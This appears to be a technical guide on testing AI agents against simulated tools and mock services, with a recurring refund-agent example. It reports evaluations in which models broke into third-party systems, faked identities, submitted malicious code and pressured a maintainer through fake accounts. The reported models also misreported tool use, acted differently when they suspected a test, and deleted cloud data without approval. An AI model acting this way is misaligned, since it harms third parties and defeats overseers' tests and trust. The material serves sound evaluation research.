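| Model at the handover | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research model, which has just seen a real company's name | Nothing | Backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of continuations |
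| | Made the company look fictional | Never backed off |
| | Added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that the situation was real | Always backed off |
| Opus 4.7, which has just found the real company's website | Nothing | Accessed the company's systems in 69% |
| | Added a record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| | Added a notice in the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost always only to read |
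| | Added a message from the operator prohibiting access | Never |

The 5.5 percent figure is a strong argument for running many continuations. In the original episode, the research model recognised the real company and stopped its attack. The continuations suggest that this was mostly luck, although it looks like a reliable safeguard from one transcript. The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. But Anthropic notes that the decisions may be so closely related that the model would carry on indefinitely.

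Because everything else stayed the same, the edits also help separate possible causes. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, and more evidence of this made no difference, but it did respond to evidence that it lacked permission. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, technical evidence of a real network raised the share of continuations in which its output mentioned that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. It went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22 percent of continuations it then looked for a simulated one.

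Anthropic also tried instructions that let the research model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the model was resumed from the point where its assigned target had gone offline, it gave up within four turns every time. A prepared state for the refund agent should likewise include a legitimate alternative, such as a working handoff to a supervisor, unless the developers want to test how it behaves without one.

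The main weakness of this method is that the lead-up may contain bad behaviour, which the model then continues. Anthropic raises this problem, along with the complication of running newer models on an older model's transcript. The choice of starting state can also reverse the conclusion. Claude Opus 5 declined to take the harmful step in every continuation of the Mythos 5 transcript but in almost no continuations of the research model's.

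### Rebuilding the scenario as a simulation

In Anthropic's second method, the model under test acts from the beginning, so it doesn't inherit another model's actions. A language model serving as the auditor sets up a similar scenario and simulates the environment. The task has no solution within its stated limits, so every model eventually faces the decision.

Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These actions included faking an identity and breaking into a third party's system. Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often such conditions arise in ordinary use, so the results estimate only the second factor in the formula above.

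A more basic problem is that the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. In 76 percent of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 believed the whole environment was simulated. In the other 24 percent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people were bots or actors. A high rate of harm in simulation is less alarming if the agent harms people only when it has good evidence that they are fictional. But Mythos 5 drew the same conclusion about real systems during the original incident, so developers can't simply discard these runs.

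A resumed transcript contains responses from real services up to the handover, but the model has to continue from decisions it might not have made. In a rebuilt scenario, the model makes the decisions itself, but every response it sees is simulated. The newer models' lower rates in the rebuilt scenario are somewhat more convincing because those models also did better in most of the resumed transcripts.

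### The UK institute's replay

AISI investigated its own July 2026 incident in a similar way. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

The replay started from a summary instead of the full transcript. In long tasks, the harness periodically compacts the conversation by replacing it with a summary that the model writes for itself. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the researchers compacted the transcript just before the model submitted the code, edited the summary and resumed the task for up to 50 turns. As in Anthropic's longer continuations, the replay ran without calling any real service. A language-model simulator with no internet access answered every tool call, using information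 from the original transcripts where it could.

A summary is much easier to edit than hundreds of tool calls, but it carries over the earlier model's mistakes. This one described real people as "personas", and the researchers had to replace such wording before they began. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and made sure every combination was consistent. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

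Mythos 5 carried on with the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 continuations with 16 clarifications. After about four clarifications, it usually said when asked directly that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it behaved the same way. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 continuations. Most of the other models tested also gave answers that didn't match their actions, although for some this mismatch largely disappeared when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

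The edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps, some directed at the maintainer, so the three attacks may partly reflect how the model resolved contradictory instructions. In at least one of them, the model discussed the contradiction in its reasoning. The report also notes that limits on a task usually appear in the system prompt or a user's message. Three attacks after an explicit prohibition are still worrying, but the test would have been cleaner without the old plan.

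The researchers also checked whether the simulator's responses supported Mythos 5's claim that the maintainer was fictional. They gave another model only the tool calls and responses from the 25 continuations with all 16 clarifications. It found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 continuations, no evidence in six and evidence for a link in one. The simulated responses therefore don't seem to explain the behaviour. Developers could run the same check on any model-based simulator.

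A separate evaluation tested eight models on 100 simulated security tasks, each starting with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were much higher, at 31 and 33 percent, but Anthropic used different scenarios and counted more kinds of harmful action.

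GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which may have made it more willing to attack. Mythos 5 raised the suspicion that the task was an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. Suspecting a test could make a model behave better than it would in real use, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

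## Checking the stand-in against the real service

The newer models in AISI's tests may have behaved better partly because they recognised a simulation. A refund agent's good score against a mock may be similarly misleading, because the agent may have learned how the mock behaves instead of how the payment service does. Developers can check the mock's fidelity in five ways, each a better guide than the last to how the agent will act on the real service.

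| Check | What developers compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Response format | Field names, types and error codes | A well-formed receipt for the wrong amount |
| State after a write | What lookups return after the same refund on both services | Effects that no lookup shows, and sequences nobody tried |
| Telling real from simulated | Whether a judge, usually a language model, can pick out the real trajectory | Plausible errors, and anything the judge tends to overlook |
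| Agent behaviour | How often the same agent makes the same kinds of decision on both | Rare behaviour, and errors that cancel out |
| Training transfer | Whether training on the stand-in improves results on the real service | Which parts of the stand-in were wrong |

A script can check the format of every response with almost no effort, and most of ClawsBench's conformance tests do this. Checking state takes more work. The developers open a test account on the real service, set up a matching one in the mock, and send both the same requests. They might refund $40 of an $80 charge, repeat the request with the same idempotency key, then try to refund $50, looking up the charge after each step. The lookups from the two services should match, apart from identifiers and times. Comparing only the responses to the refund requests is not enough, because EnvSimBench's simulators often returned the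 right response while getting the state wrong.

Taking these sequences from the agent's own episodes is better than writing them by hand, because whoever forgot a rule when building the mock will probably forget to test it too. Even if 100 randomly chosen sequences all agree, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 3 percent, since at that rate all 100 would still agree about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

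A stand-in that passes a later check still needs the earlier ones. Firefly's training carried over to retail support tasks, but its stateless stand-in would be useless for measuring how often an agent pays a customer twice. For a refund agent, the state check should probably come first.

### Forecasting how a chat model will behave

Comparing an agent's behaviour on both services is awkward when nobody wants to let an untested agent loose on the real one. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, got around this by forecasting a model's behaviour before release and checking the forecast afterwards. Their method has five steps:

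1. Sample messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds with a fixed set of graders. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

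Each conversation is in effect a prepared lead-up, and the new model takes over just after the user's message. It writes only one response, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

The main study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool results or producing disallowed sexual content. The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release. After the release, it revised them using an improved simulation, before anyone on the team had seen the real rates.

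OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median forecast error of 1.5×. The error is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller, so forecasting 10 cases per 100,000 when the real rate is 15 per 100,000 gives an error of 1.5×.

When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen for their difficulty, covers only some of the categories. In those categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of 13 such changes, compared with seven of 13 for the usual test.

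Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's exact rates of misbehavior about as well as simply assuming they would match GPT-5.2's, and it was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories. It did better where the rate really changed, beating that assumption in eight of those 11 categories. The method therefore seems more useful for warning that a rate will change than for measuring it precisely.

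Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate in fact tripled. However, step 3's search for new misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

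People without access to OpenAI's data can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75× to 2.44×, and the simulation identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9 percent of the time. Old lead-ups from a different group of users therefore still provide some information, but not much.

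OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. The wrongful refund from the previous section, at one episode in 8,000, would be common enough to measure, since 200,000 episodes would contain about 25.

### Finding out where the error comes from

A bad forecast can have two causes. The simulated environment may differ from the real one, or the lead-ups may differ from the conversations that users go on to have with the new model. Williams and colleagues separate these causes by rerunning a model on its own conversations. Let r(X) be the real rate of some misbehaviour in model X, and r(X → Y) the simulated rate when X continues conversations that users had with model Y. Then

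r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The left side is the forecast error. The first bracket compares GPT-5.4's simulated responses with its real ones on the same kind of conversation, so only the environment can explain a difference. In the second bracket, the model and the environment stay fixed, and only the source of the lead-ups changes.

The two errors can cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the lead-ups double it, the forecast will be correct even though the simulation is wrong, and developers who check only the final forecast won't notice.

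For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5×, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast's error (21/2.5).

But "environment" covers more than tools. Williams and colleagues suspect the miss came mainly from the sampling pipeline, the software that ran the model, which differed from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. The miss is a good reason to test the whole setup, but weak evidence about simulated tool responses in particular. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports the same kind of rerun for GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.5×, and some of the gaps were too large to be explained by chance.

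A shop that already has a refund agent in service can test its mock by taking 1,000 logged episodes, cutting each one just before the refund decision, and having the same agent continue against the mock. Suppose the agent issued a refund in 30 percent of the logged episodes but does so in 45 percent of the reruns. The standard error of that difference is about two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and the developers should check whether the mock, the prompt or the harness differs from the live setup. If they had also switched to a new agent, they couldn't tell whether the agent or the mock caused the difference.

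### Simulated tools for 120,000 coding trajectories

Williams and colleagues ran a separate experiment on coding agents, where tools and state matter far more than in chat. They sampled about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent, choosing from those for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the originals. GPT-5.5 now redid the final turn of each, and a second language model, GPT-5.4 again, wrote the tool responses with four aids:

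- the original trajectory, so that an identical call could get the identical result, including failures such as a lost connection
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run any command that needed no network
- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

This combines most of the methods in the earlier sections: a recording, a restored copy of the state, a cache and live reads. It also has some of their weaknesses. As in any replay, the original trajectory helps less when the new model takes a very different path.

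In the realism test, a judge saw the shared lead-up and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without any of the four aids, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6 percent of pairs. With all four, it did so in 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Each aid appeared to help on its own, and the gains were cumulative.

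The judge was also GPT-5.4, which weakens the result because a model will probably miss the same errors when judging a response as when writing it. Agents also tuned the simulator's and the judge's prompts against each other over eight rounds. That made the judge stricter, but it may also have fitted the simulator to this particular judge.

Later tests with a different judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave lower figures. The simulated ending won 42 percent of the time in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 percent in the test of GPT-6 Astra described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The models under test also changed, so the stronger judge may not be the only reason for the drop. Both figures are still far above 11.6 percent.

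A win rate close to 50 percent can hide serious errors on writes, just as a simulator's average accuracy can. Suppose nine in ten pairs contain only reads, on which the judge has to guess, and the tenth contains a write whose effects the simulator always gets obviously wrong. The simulated ending would still win 45 percent of the time. Developers should therefore report the win rate separately for episodes with writes.

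The coding experiment also compared behaviour, which is more convincing evidence than the judge's verdicts. When GPT-5.4 continued its own coding conversations with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. OpenAI's July card adds that the simulation forecast more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use then showed increases of a similar size. Some of the lead-ups came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which should have made the forecast easier.

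### How agents recognise simulated tools

Unlike a judge, which is asked to look for signs of simulation, an agent may notice them unprompted and change its behaviour. In OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of trajectories, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76 percent, but that traffic came from several models, so Astra's higher rate may be due as much to the model itself as to the simulated tools.

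This matters because Astra also appeared safer in the simulation, with 34 flags for severe misbehaviour compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53 percent. If the counts are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is roughly 30 to 69 percent. When OpenAI dropped every task on which either model had voiced suspicion, the reduction was about 57 percent. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

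An agent can recognise a test from the task itself or from its environment, for example when a tool response looks invented. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They began with Petri, an open-source program in which a language model plays both the user and the tools. Without enough guidance, that model often gave the agent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake responses. So the researchers logged the requests that Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, sends to its model, and copied Claude Code's tools and its way of managing long conversations.

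To check realism, the researchers took real Claude Code sessions from their own institute, had a model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in the simulated environment. Because the tasks were the same, any remaining clue had to come from the environment. Most models did worse than chance when shown a real and a simulated trajectory and asked which was the test. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time. The models could still identify the test when the tasks were designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, often because the stakes were unusually high.

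An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is less of a problem when it comes from the task itself than when it comes from a fake-looking receipt. A live agent may also wonder whether someone is testing it when a real customer demands an unjustified refund, but it wouldn't see such a receipt in real use.

Holding the task constant is a good design, and developers of a refund agent could copy it by running ordinary refunds as well as the traps through the mock. But the comparison was flawed because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real sessions, while each judging model produced the simulated ones. A model may therefore have been comparing writing styles as well as tool responses.

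The models in that study are also old by now. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with simulated tools in 2026, the model sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation, according to OpenAI's system card. Newer models may detect a stand-in that older ones did not, so developers should repeat the check with each new agent. They can also search the agent's reasoning for remarks about fake tools and treat each one as a bug report. For example, if an agent remarks that refund number 12345 looks invented, developers can replace it with a more realistic one in a few minutes.

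### Training on deliberately varied conditions

No stand-in will match the real service exactly, so some developers deliberately vary theirs to keep the agent from relying on any one version. The idea comes from robotics, where researchers randomise friction, lighting and weights in a simulator so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range of conditions the robot has practised in. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this with tool-using models in *AgentRobustBench*.

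The benchmark applies 22 kinds of disturbance to 199 short tasks that each require a correct tool call. Every kind corresponds to a reported bug in agent software or a published finding. The table shows the typical effect on 21 models.

| Disturbance | Example | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A typo in the user's request | Under 5 points |
| Extra tools | Two tools with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
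| Misleading labels | A worse tool with "Fast" in its name | About 40 points |
| Runtime faults | The first call times out, or the service rejects a parameter it used to accept | About 30 points |

Zhou and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples with the first three kinds of disturbance, leaving out runtime faults to see whether the training would carry over to them. After a runtime fault, this model got 41 percent of tasks right, compared with 32 percent for an otherwise identical model trained on clean examples. Runtime faults lowered the new model's score by 23.1 points and the other model's by 31.5, so the drop was about 27 percent smaller.

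The same model dropped by 23.7 points before either kind of training. Training on clean examples apparently made it more fragile, while the varied examples avoided that damage but did not bring the drop much below 23.7 points. The final success rate was still higher than the untrained model's 37 percent.

The gain came from the model giving up less often. Over about 1,200 tests with runtime faults, it gave up without making another call in 240, down from 380, while wrong calls rose slightly, from 428 to 462. This is a clear improvement for a search tool but could be harmful for refunds, because some timeouts follow a refund that went through, and the benchmark gives full marks for repeating the correct call after any fault. A payment agent's score should depend on whether it checks the payment's status before retrying.

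Training directly on a disturbance also seems to work better than relying on transfer from other kinds. Training on only typos and extra tools raised accuracy on misleading labels from 18.8 to 23.0 percent. Including misleading labels in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3 percent. Runtime faults would probably show the same pattern, but Zhou and colleagues did not train on them. Their faults were also scripted messages in single-turn tasks, so the study shows transfer between kinds of simulated disturbance and doesn't measure results on a live service.

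Developers of a refund agent could vary whatever they are unsure of or expect to change, such as delays, the wording of errors and the order of notifications. They should not vary the rule that refunds can't exceed the charge, or the agent will learn that it can sometimes refund more.

### Noticing that the real service has changed

A mock that matched the payment service in March may be wrong by December. The provider may announce the change, so developers should save the API's version number with every recording and read the release notes. But providers don't announce every change, and a shop's own settings can change too.

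A daily set of probe requests will catch some of the rest. The developers send the same requests to the real service and to the stand-in, with reads going to a live or test account and writes only to a test account. Sequences such as "refund, look up, refund again" belong in the set, because a change to a rule may not show in any single response. If a change affects a share p of requests, n randomly chosen probes will catch it with probability

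1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Catching a change that affects 1 percent of requests with 95 percent probability takes about 300 probes. A fixed set of 20 will mostly detect changes that affect many requests, or changes in the specific calls it includes.

Once an agent is deployed, its logs are a better source of real responses to check the stand-in against. For each logged response, developers can run the same request through the stand-in and compare the results. This requires no extra calls to the real service and covers the requests that agents actually make. Before comparing a lookup that follows a refund, developers have to re-execute the episode's earlier writes in the stand-in.

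Many differences between the stand-in and the real service will be harmless. A new balance only means that the data has changed, but if a second full refund succeeds, the service's rules have changed or it has a serious fault. Services also have brief outages, so it makes sense to repeat a failed probe before alerting anyone. A rising number of misses usually comes from a new agent or new tasks producing requests that nobody recorded, rather than from a change in the service.

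### When to re-record

If the service adds an optional field to its receipts, the old recordings will probably still work for a while. But the developers should update the stand-in before the next training run if the service changes in a way that affects what a careful agent should do, such as a shorter lifetime for idempotency keys or a new approval step for large refunds. Usually they need to re-record only the affected calls. They also have to rebuild any prepared starting state whose transcript contains the old responses, or the agent will see one version of the service before the handover point and another after it.

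Customers change over time, as services do. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt explain part of this variation, but the researchers still suggest drawing lead-ups from the most recent conversations. A shop could replace some of its prepared episodes every month, even if the payment service stays the same.

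Each update to the stand-in makes old and new scores harder to compare. OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its simulation pipeline. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the old stand-in and running one unchanged agent on both versions. If that agent scores 70 percent on the old version and 64 percent on the new one, a new agent that scores 66 percent on the new version is probably better, even though its score is below the first agent's original 70 percent.
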